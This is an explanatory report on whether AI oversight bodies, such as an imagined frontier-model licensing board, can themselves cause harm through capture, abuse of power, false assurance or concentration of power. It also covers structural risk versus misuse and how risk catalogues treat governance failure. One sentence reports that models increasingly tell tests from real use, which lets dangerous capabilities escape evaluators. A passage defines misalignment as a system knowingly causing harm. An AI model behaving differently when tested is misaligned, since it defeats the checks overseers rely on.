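# Are the institutions that govern AI themselves a source of risk or abuse?

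## What does it mean to call an AI oversight body a risk or a source of abuse?

An AI oversight body is an organisation that sets or enforces rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), or checks whether they comply. Some are government agencies and some are private auditors. Others are self-regulatory organisations, which an industry pays for and a public agency usually supervises. Oversight bodies are one kind of governance structure, a term that covers any law, agency, standard-setter, auditor, company rule or treaty meant to reduce harm from AI.

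Debate about these structures mostly concerns whether they are strong enough, but they can also do harm. A regulator may approve a dangerous model, shield the companies it oversees from new competitors, or punish a company because a minister dislikes its owner. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which proposes adapting bank capital rules to AI companies, Mehta (2026) observed that plans for governing AI rarely confront "the regulator itself as the threat".

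The question matters in late 2026 because governments are choosing what kind of regulator to build. In the United States, three rival bills in Congress would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The country may already have something close to licensing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that the Trump administration's steps since April 2026 together amount to a licensing regime, although the president's order of 2 June disclaimed any such requirement. In June, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

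Britain faces a similar choice. It has a respected public laboratory for testing models, the AI Security Institute, but no law on frontier AI safety. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment.

Early choices may be hard to undo. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) argued that decisions about funding, access and secrecy could determine whether an American body lasts for decades or needs rebuilding after its first crisis. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described a dilemma over timing, in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for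 conclusive evidence.

### What exists now

The oldest layer of AI oversight is company safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will manage risks as their models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary. Government institutes such as Britain's test models but cannot give orders. Binding law is patchy. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Private auditors are arriving quickly, and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors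 by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Governments have also issued international declarations, such as the one after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which recognised particular dangers at the frontier of AI.

Most AI oversight bodies are existing agencies that have taken on a new task. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 144 governance actors outside the leading AI powers and found that only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Four in five of the actors existed before they took on AI duties. The typical body's staff, habits and relations with industry therefore come from its earlier work.

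### An invented licensing board

An imaginary oversight body makes the arguments easier to follow, because real ones differ so much. Suppose a country creates a licensing board for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The companies that build these models, called frontier developers, may not release one until the board approves it. The board can demand access to the model and to the developer's test records. It can approve a model, refuse it or attach conditions, and it can later order the developer to withdraw a model the board has approved.

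The board has a budget of $100 million a year and a staff of 250, of whom 150 are technical evaluators. Developers pay $60 million of the budget through licence fees, and the legislature pays the other $40 million.

These figures are fictional but plausible. ArcaMax reported that a House of Representatives draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year, on top of licence fees, for the federal centre that tests AI models. The board's powers are also in the middle of the range that American legislators have considered. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes a lighter scheme, in which an official writes rules, receives incident reports and licenses private verifiers. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill at the other end of the range, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence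 whose secretary would decide what counts as "advanced" AI and issue permits to work on it.

### Hazard, risk and harm

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Harm is damage to people, property, liberty or the working of a society. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so an unlikely catastrophe can be about as large a risk as a likely nuisance.

The licensing board's power to withdraw a model is a hazard from the day the law takes effect, even if every board member is honest, because a hospital or a power company may come to depend on a model that the board can remove. The size of the risk depends on how likely the board is to use the power badly and how severe the consequences would be. Harm occurs only when a withdrawal does damage.

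People who call a regulator "dangerous" may mean that it is a hazard, that it has caused harm, or that it poses a risk, and each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Reading the statute is enough to establish a hazard. A claim of harm needs a record of events. A claim about risk needs some estimate of probability, which for new institutions usually has to come from older industries or from argument, because the institutions have hardly any history.

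Risk analysts use the term "countervailing risk" for a new risk created by a measure taken to reduce another one. Calling a licensing board a countervailing risk does not imply that a country should abolish it, because the risk it reduces may be far larger.

### Four ways an oversight body can do harm

The simplest meaning is governance failure, in which rules and oversight are too weak, slow or badly designed to manage the risks they are meant to address. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, defines it similarly and stresses the failure to keep pace with AI development.

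A weak regulator may leave the public no worse off than having no regulator, but it does harm when people trust it. Suppose a hospital would have tested a new model on its own patients' records, but skips the test because the licensing board has approved the model. If the board's review was poor, the hospital is less safe than it would have been without a board. Mehta concedes that his own scheme could produce this kind of false assurance by importing "the appearance of rigour" from banking without the conditions that make bank rules work. Even a conscientious evaluator can miss a dangerous capability, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported.

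Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971. A company with a lot at stake in a rule has a strong reason to try to influence the people who write it, while each member of the public has little at stake and rarely takes part. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) adds that capture does not require corruption. It can result from the industry's greater expertise, officials moving between the agency and the companies, or industry influence over which questions reach the agenda.

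Abuse of power means using an official power for a purpose, or in a manner, that the grant of that power does not justify. It usually benefits the official or the government of the day. Mehta lists several forms it could take in AI. An agency could spy on companies' capabilities under the guise of safety reporting, force them to cooperate with intelligence services, order them to build hidden means of access into their systems, or retaliate against a company that has fallen out of political favour. An agency can do all this while being very strict about safety, so evidence that a regulator is tough on industry is not enough to show that it is trustworthy.

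The remaining danger is concentration of power, in which control over AI, or over others by means of AI, ends up with so few people or institutions that others can no longer check it. Every step may be lawful. A legislature might give the licensing board an emergency power, then a police function, then exemption from court review, each time for a respectable reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread access to AI is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain both how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. By that standard, a large agency with wide powers is unchecked only if courts, voters and legislators can no longer overrule it.

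A single decision can be consistent with several of these explanations. The licensing board might refuse a small developer's model because the model is unsafe, because the board's evaluators took their idea of a safe model from the large companies where they used to work, or because the chair is doing a favour for a minister whom the developer has criticised. The refusal letter could read the same in all three cases, so an outsider would need the test results, the meeting records and the board's treatment of comparable models to tell them apart.

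### What belongs to the ordinary costs of regulation

The four harms differ from the ordinary burdens of regulation because they either defeat its purpose or take it out of the public's control. Even an honest and competent licensing board would make developers pay fees and fill in forms. A useful medical model might reach patients two months late, and some small companies would give up. These burdens arise when regulation works roughly as its designers intended, and a legislature can know about them in advance and decide whether the protection justifies them.

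Some writers group abuses of power with the costs of regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight "governance traps", which include both the use of protective systems for surveillance, an abuse of power, and the burden on small firms, which is normally a cost. The list also includes compliance theatre, in which process replaces results, and the chilling of innovation that occurs when severe penalties and vague rules lead companies to avoid things the regulator would have allowed. Mehta has separate entries for capture, abuse by the agency, compliance costs that favour large companies, and slower innovation.

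The line between an ordinary burden of oversight and a risk or abuse is not always clear, though. A high fixed cost of compliance protects large companies from small competitors whether or not anyone planned it. A high fee is an ordinary burden, perhaps a foolish one, if the legislature misjudged it, but it is evidence of capture if large companies lobbied for it because they knew their rivals could not pay. Ordinary burdens can also add up to a failure of regulation. Carvão and colleagues count regulation as a failure when it misses its stated objectives or does net social harm, and enough honest delays could meet that test.

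### Risk and abuse

An AI oversight body, such as a licensing board, is a risk if it may cause harm, whether or not anyone is at fault. Calling it a source of abuse means that someone is misusing its power or will do so. That claim requires a person, a power they hold, and a purpose or way of using it that the grant of power does not justify.

Plenty of institutional risk involves no wrongdoing inside the institution. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that a body with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Its staff could behave perfectly and the danger would remain. False assurance, likewise, can come from evaluators who did their best with tests that could not find what they were looking for. In the other direction, a petty official who delays one application out of spite has abused a power, yet the risk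 to society is slight. (Abuse is a relative of what risk analysts call misuse, as distinct from accidents and from structural risks, which arise from incentives and institutions.)

Investigation, dismissal and prosecution are suited to abuse, but they don't fix risks such as a bad test or a database that is tempting to misuse, which call for redesign. Risk and abuse can also be combined when one group builds a system and another abuses it. Mehta warns that a hostile government could inherit a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily and use it for its own ends without changing its structure. The founders would have created the opportunity for abuse without committing any themselves.

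### The principal-agent problem

Economists use the principal-agent relationship to explain why delegated power goes wrong. One party, the principal, gives another, the agent, a task to carry out on the principal's behalf. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes this relationship in public administration, where the principal may be an elected official, a supervisor or the public, and where control is always imperfect. Problems arise when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. The second condition is a form of information asymmetry, which in AI regulation most often means that a company knows much more than its overseer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that this asymmetry can persist even after the agent has acted.

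Citizens who rely on the licensing board are in this position. They see its approvals and refusals but not how carefully the evaluators worked, and the results are only weak evidence of that care. Suppose, for illustration, that developers submit ten models a year, that each has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that any dangerous model the board approves causes a visible disaster within the year. A careful board catches 80% of the dangerous models and a careless board catches 20%. The chance that a given submission leads to disaster is then 1% under the careful board (0.05 × 0.20) and 4% under the careless one (0.05 × 0.80). Over ten submissions, the chance of a year without disaster is about 90% under the careful board (0.99^10) and about 66% under the careless one (0.96^10).

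A year without disaster is therefore weak evidence that a board is doing good work. After such a year, a citizen who started with no idea which kind of board the country had would be only about 58% confident that it was the careful kind. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because many harms are slow or hard to trace to a particular model.

The board, which acts for the public, has the same problem with the developers it tries to supervise, who know their own models far better than it does. Its legal right of access helps, but many evaluators have no such right. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, so the evaluator sees what the company chooses to show and may be unable to tell the public what was missing.

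Few citizens can test a frontier model, so the public can hardly do the oversight board's work itself. It can appoint an inspector to watch the board, which adds a second check, but the public will find the inspector's diligence about as hard to judge as the board's.

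## How do analysts tell a structural risk from misuse by individuals?

A licensing board might approve a dangerous AI model because an official took a bribe, or because the board has too few examiners to test models properly. Dismissing the official would deal with the bribery, but the shortage of examiners would get worse if the board dismissed one of them.

Analysts of AI risk distinguish misuse from structural risk. Misuse requires someone who deliberately uses an AI system, or their power over one, for a wrongful end. Structural risk comes from incentives and institutions, so it would remain largely unchanged if any one person or company behaved differently. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an article by the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, introduced the idea to AI policy.

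### Looking beyond the last step

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most discussions of AI risk divided harms into misuse and accidents. A criminal who clones a voice to trick someone out of their savings is misusing AI, while a self-driving car crash caused by the system misreading the road is an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found both categories useful, but objected that they direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system malfunctions. Policy then concentrates on the same step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The causes often go back much further and offer more opportunities to intervene.

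Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. If this interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a disaster while working as intended, without anyone having to misuse them.

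To tell the perspectives apart, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would happen if one agent changed. People who focus on misuse imagine that the malicious person had different motives or no access to the technology. People who focus on accidents imagine a more careful or competent engineer. Either change would make the harm much less likely. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would not change the level of risk much. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

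Some invented numbers show how this counterfactual test works. Suppose 50 people ski on a slope and each has an independent 5% chance of setting off an avalanche. The chance of at least one avalanche is about 92.3% (1 − 0.95^50). Keeping one skier at home would reduce it only to about 91.9%, whereas a change to the slope that halved every skier's chance would reduce it to about 71.8%. If only one person ever skied there, keeping that person at home would remove the risk.

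### How AI and its surroundings affect each other

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe two directions of influence. In one, AI changes the environment in which people make decisions, so that even competent and well-meaning people feel pressure to take risks. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. If AI helped a state find its rival's hidden missiles, the rival might feel that it had to strike first in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if neither side used AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also say that AI could make markets more monopolistic if it gives large companies a growing cost advantage.

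In the other direction, existing institutions and incentives affect how people build and use AI. For example, military planners who know that autonomous weapons can fail may still adopt them if they expect an adversary's weapons to operate at machine speed. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) adds feedback loops, in which the two directions reinforce each other. A race between companies could lead them to release AI systems early, and those systems could then speed up the race.

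An oversight body belongs mainly to the second direction, since it is one of the institutions that affect how companies build AI. It also has its own structure, including a budget, deadlines, rules for appointing staff and people it cannot risk offending.

### The Uber crash of 2018

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structure affecting AI is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Although commentators first blamed the car's vision system, Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that the car had detected Herzberg in time to brake, but engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake. In their account, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting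 the self-driving unit.

The official findings, published nine months after the article, complicate this story. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. By the time it registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Fortune (2018) reported the company's earlier explanation, that it wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior".

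These reasons are technical, and the NTSB did not mention competitors or the chief executive in its formal findings. Career pressure may still have made the engineers more willing to accept the trade-off, but the case for a structural explanation is stronger if it is based on what the NTSB found.

The NTSB named the backup driver's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). By the simplest version of the counterfactual test, the crash was an individual failure, because Herzberg would probably have lived if the driver had behaved differently.

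But the NTSB also noted that humans are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures, especially systems that rarely fail. About five months before the crash, Uber had made the driver's job harder by removing the second operator from its test cars. Supervisors rarely watched the footage from the cameras facing the drivers, and the self-driving unit had no safety division. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. With that many trips under those conditions, some driver was likely to look away at a dangerous moment. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported.

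That chain led to the state government as well. The NTSB listed the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Eight days after the crash, the governor had Uber's testing suspended, yet 20 months later other developers could still test cars in Arizona in the same way. Arizona had in effect run the counterfactual test by taking away one company, and much of the risk remained. (Uber could reduce the risk from its own cars, and did. It brought back the second operator and the Volvo brake before it resumed testing elsewhere.)

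The crash shows that the test needs to be stated more carefully. Analysts should compare the driver with an ordinary person in the same seat, since almost any system is safe if everyone in it is perfect. They should also consider the risk over many trips, because a different driver might have prevented this death without making the next one much less likely.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

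Dafoe later contributed to a more detailed scheme at Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) divides risks from AI into four areas according to the kind of measure that would reduce them. Misuse occurs when a user instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an AI managing a power grid overloads a line because nobody told it that the line needed repair.

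Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where "no single agent is at fault". Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. Shah and colleagues add that the causes develop slowly enough that society would, in principle, have plenty of time to respond. One of their examples is a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over more political and economic responsibilities.

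The scheme needs adapting before anyone can use it on a regulator. Its definition of misuse covers people who give harmful instructions to an AI system, but a corrupt official misuses a legal power and may never use the system. Its definition of structural risk combines two conditions, that nobody is individually at fault and that no single change would have prevented the harm, but one can be true without the other.

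If all five members of a licensing board took bribes and voted to approve a dangerous model, replacing any one of them would not prevent the harm, because the other four would still be a majority. Yet all five are plainly at fault. A better test for such cases is whether the harm would persist if everyone involved were replaced with ordinary, reasonably honest people while the rules, budget and incentives stayed the same. With such people on the board, the dangerous model would probably not be approved. A harm that persists after such a replacement is much more likely to be structural.

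### New institutions as the remedy

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of the scope of their paper, partly because a developer can do little about them alone. They write that such risks often require "new norms or institutions". Zwetsloot and Dafoe had reached a similar conclusion. They observed that a country's legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives of a whole industry through regulation and legal liability, and that the biggest obstacle is usually regulators' lack of resources and competence. They also noted that no overarching authority can impose a solution on problems between countries.

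If institutions are the remedy for structural risk, their own incentives matter. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026), which analyses how organisations decide what values AI systems should follow, argues that every institutional order has its own typical benefits and structural risks. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study warns that those with the most responsibility have structural reasons not to act on it unless outside pressure forces them to. The NTSB, for example, listed Arizona's transport department among the causes, although the department was supposed to be part of the solution.

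Few people may be checking for this kind of failure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, does not design its list of risks around structural ones, although it does not oppose auditing them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, describes the structural risks of such agents as mostly theoretical so far. That may be fair for effects that would appear only if agents replaced human workers on a large scale. But structural risks in which institutions affect AI systems have a longer record, which includes the Uber crash.

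### Does "structural" let people off too lightly?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger considers most of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI to be structural, like climate change. He expects reckless deployment by people who are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He argues that "accident" is the wrong word for such a catastrophe because it suggests that nobody could have seen it coming, when the developers should have known better and some almost certainly did. He also rejects "misuse", which suggests that somebody wanted a catastrophe, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

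Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" does remove blame, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger granted that this was a good point, but still worried that people who hear about accidents will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that reward less caution.

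Shah seems to be right about the words. Another participant, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station, assigned plenty of blame despite its name. Krueger's point about incentives holds whichever word people use. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) draw lessons about structural failure from the 737 MAX crashes, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The same disaster can evidently be an accident, have structural causes and leave someone to blame. Barkett and colleagues argue that organisations building AI face the same dynamics as in these disasters, however capable their systems become.

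The danger Shah identified is a practical one for oversight bodies. For example, a minister who cuts a regulator's budget after reading a warning about unsafe approvals may later call the resulting disaster a "systemic failure". That description could be accurate and still leave out the minister's decision to cut the budget.

### A perspective rather than a category

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum essay co-written by AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, questions whether structural risks are a category at all. It treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. This means looking for incentives that make even competent, well-intentioned people more likely to do something harmful. If this perspective applies to any risk, it makes little sense to ask, as Krueger did, what share of AI risk is structural. It is more useful to ask how much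 changing incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures.

In a later comment, the essay's main author went further and called much of this terminology an unnecessary abstraction. In the author's view, things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of all three. Analysts could label each case by its main cause, but it is unclear how they would decide which cause that is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise predicts that most real risks will combine several causes.

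Another comment on the essay is more favourable to categories and recommends a legal scale that runs from intent through oblique intent, recklessness and negligence to accident. Oblique intent means the person knew the harm would follow as a side effect. A reckless person knew there was a chance of harm, and a negligent person should have known. The scale is useful for judging officials because it has three steps between intent and accident. However, it grades only the person, not their working conditions. Two examiners who skip the same test may be equally negligent, even if one had a free afternoon and the other had 30 applications waiting.

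The boundary between structural risk and misuse is vague, and arguing over which label a disaster deserves is unlikely to settle much. The counterfactual test is still useful for comparing remedies. Someone who wants to make an oversight body safer can estimate how much the risk would fall if better people held the same posts, and compare that with the effect of keeping the current people and improving the rules.

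### Responsibility when many people contribute

If replacing one person would not have prevented a harm, it can seem that nobody is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results.

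Thompson judged each official's responsibility by asking whether their act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He rejected the two usual approaches. One holds the person at the top responsible for everything, even things that person could not have known about or controlled. The other holds the whole organisation responsible, which treats an official who objected the same as one who lied. He concluded that individual officials bear responsibility more often than these approaches suggest.

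The philosophers Braham and van Hees separate two situations that Thompson's phrase covers. In a responsibility void, people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Suppose the licensing board approves a dangerous model after a hurried review. The examiner may be responsible for the missing test, the chair for telling the public the review was thorough, and the legislators for a budget too small for thorough reviews. Responsibility would then be fragmented, because each of them is responsible for part of the outcome and nobody is responsible for all of it.

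Another account of responsibility starts with the people harmed. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young described Sandy, an imaginary single mother who faces homelessness after her landlord sells the building. Everyone she deals with obeys the law and treats her decently, but rents, transport and large deposits leave her with nowhere to live. Young called this structural injustice. It exists when social processes put whole groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities, even though most people involved are only pursuing their own goals within accepted rules.

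Young thought that people who break a rule deserve blame, but not the many people whose ordinary conduct keeps an unjust process going. She thought they have a forward-looking duty to work with others to change the process, and she expected more of those with more power over it. In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected that people who keep ignoring this duty eventually deserve blame. Her objection is persuasive in the case of a regulator. Legislators may be blameless in the first year that a board lacks examiners, but they are harder to excuse after the board has warned them five years in a row.

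A badly designed oversight body, like an underfunded board, creates a structural risk for everyone. It is also a structural injustice in Young's sense if the danger or the cost falls systematically on a group that has little power to avoid it, such as patients in public hospitals that cannot afford to test AI models themselves.

### Three failures at the licensing board

The imaginary licensing board could approve the same dangerous model in three different ways.

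In one case, a developer pays an official $200,000 to ignore a failed safety test. This is abuse of power because the harm disappears when one person is replaced. An ordinary official in the same post would have read the result and refused to approve the model.

In another case, the official is an honest examiner with too much work. Suppose the law requires the board to review every significant update to a model, and a full review takes 400 hours. An examiner who works 1,600 hours a year can complete four, but the board assigns her ten, which leaves 160 hours for each. She drops the slowest tests, including one that would have revealed the danger. An equally competent replacement would have no more time, and even someone who worked twice as fast could complete only eight full reviews. Since the harm would largely remain if she were replaced, the board needs more examiners or fewer reviews.

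An overworked examiner's shortcuts may also become routine in her office. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from earlier technological disasters to AI, warns that people can come to treat risk management activities as ends in themselves, regardless of whether they reduce risk. Examiners might fill in every box on the form without finding out whether the model is safe. But an examiner who certifies a test she never ran has still lied, and her workload explains the lie without fully excusing it.

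In the third case, the board depends on developers for $60 million of its $100 million budget. Suppose five developers pay $12 million each. If one stopped seeking licences in the country, the board would lose 12% of its income and might have to cut 30 of its 250 jobs. When a large developer submits a doubtful model, the chair never mentions this, but everyone in the room knows it. The board approves the model with conditions it would have thought inadequate for a small company, even though nobody has been bribed and the board isn't short of time. A new chair would have the same budget and the same worry. This is one way regulatory capture can happen.

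Industry funding does not make such leniency inevitable. A brave chair might still refuse the model, and the pressure would be much weaker if developers owed a fixed levy whether or not they sought a licence. The result of the counterfactual test also depends on which person is replaced. Replacing the chair would change little, but a different finance minister might change how the country pays for the board. Analysts therefore have to specify which posts the test covers, since somebody could alter almost every structure.

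Even in the bribery case, the institution's structure affects how often the misuse would happen. Suppose that one official in ten would accept a large bribe, and that developers offer one on ten separate occasions. If a single official can approve a model, the chance that at least one bribe succeeds is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If two officials must approve each model independently, a developer has to bribe both, which would work one time in a hundred. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts then falls to about 10% (1 − 0.99^10). Requiring two approvals reduces the risk by giving dishonest officials far less opportunity, even though officials are no more honest than before.

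If a board requires only one official's signature, dismissing a corrupt official leaves the next one with the same temptation. Requiring a second signature helps only if the two officials decide independently. If the same manager controls both of their promotions, a developer may need to bribe only the manager.

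## Do catalogues of AI risk count failed governance as a risk?

Nobody will estimate how much a better licensing board would reduce a risk unless they first recognize that the board itself can go wrong. Many people who plan for AI risks start from a catalogue, and two of the best known treat institutions differently. The AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain, has a category for governance failure. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 has no such category and discusses weak institutions as something that makes risks harder to manage.

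The difference matters because policymakers and companies use the repository to inform their own AI governance, as Burnham reported in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. A danger missing from the list is less likely to get a budget or an official responsible for it.

### How the MIT repository came to include it

The repository's creators gathered risks from earlier frameworks, which were hard to merge because they divided up the subject so differently. One might have a heading as broad as "diffusion of responsibility", while another had an entry as narrow as noisy training data. The researchers therefore classified the risks in two ways, by cause and by subject. By 2026 they had collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and most fitted into 24 subdomains within seven domains.

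The repository lists governance failure as subdomain 6.5 and defines it as "inadequate regulatory frameworks and oversight mechanisms" that cannot keep pace with AI. It belongs to the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, which also includes inequality and the race between AI developers.

The researchers filed each documented risk under the single subdomain that fitted it best, but the subdomains still overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could go under weapons or dangerous capabilities. Governance failure overlaps with far more of the other subdomains, because a better regulator might have prevented almost any of the harms they cover.

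Iluobe and Selvan (2026) have since built on the category in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, treating governance failure and power centralisation as leading examples of what they call structural safety. They read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies, and found that discussion of safety was mostly about near-term problems such as disinformation and biased algorithms, with little attention to concentration of power or the erosion of democracy. They attribute the gap partly to scarce resources and partly to large technology companies' influence over policy agendas. It may also exist because a government writing its own strategy has little incentive to list itself as a danger.

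### Where the international report puts institutions

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is close to what other analysts call misuse, and malfunctions range from unreliable answers to a loss of human control over AI. The systemic category has only two sections, on labour markets and on human autonomy, and none on failing institutions. Institutional problems appear in the next chapter, on risk management, under the heading "Technical and institutional challenges".

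This arrangement is defensible because failed governance can make AI risks worse without being a kind of AI risk itself. Bengio and colleagues also deliberately narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped subjects that the 2025 edition had covered, such as bias and copyright. A shortage of examiners at an agency would fall outside that scope too.

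The drawback is that readers who go straight to the chapter on risks will find weapons, cyberattacks and unemployment, but no entry for regulatory failure. They have to read on to learn that the institutions meant to deal with these risks have problems too.

### What 272 experts thought

The repository's categories also made it possible to compare the seriousness of governance failure with that of other risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

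The experts considered the 24 subdomains over the following five years, in two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Each expert rated only the subjects they knew about. 155 experts claimed expertise in governance failure, compared with 80 in power centralisation and 68 in competitive dynamics (the race between developers or states). Only 12 said they worked for a government.

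The study puts the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics and governance failure at between 14% and 17% under business as usual. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* puts the figure for governance failure alone at 14%. The table compares governance failure with the two risks closest to it.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5), business as usual | Mean severity, pragmatic mitigations | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
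|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance failure | at most 3.44 | at most 3.08 | 14% | 5–10% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 2.96–3.13 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 2.94–3.11 | 18.0% | 11% |

The limits and ranges in the table follow from other findings in the study. Governance failure was not among the five risks with the highest mean severity, the fifth of which scored 3.44. Mitigations reduced every risk's mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points. With mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, but only five exceeded 10%, and governance failure was not one of them.

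The experts thus considered governance failure a serious risk, though somewhat less serious than the other two. The order is uncertain, because the 14% estimate for governance failure falls inside the 95% confidence intervals for both competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%). The gap is clearer after mitigations, when power centralisation remains at 11%. One expert said this risk persists because the companies developing AI are often also the best placed to profit from it.

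The second scenario is an odd fit for governance failure, though, because a government that takes effective measures is to that extent not failing. The scenario therefore changes the problem itself, whereas with most risks it changes what governments do about the problem. The remaining 5–10% presumably covers the possibility that governments make a reasonable effort and fail anyway.

### What the severity scale measures

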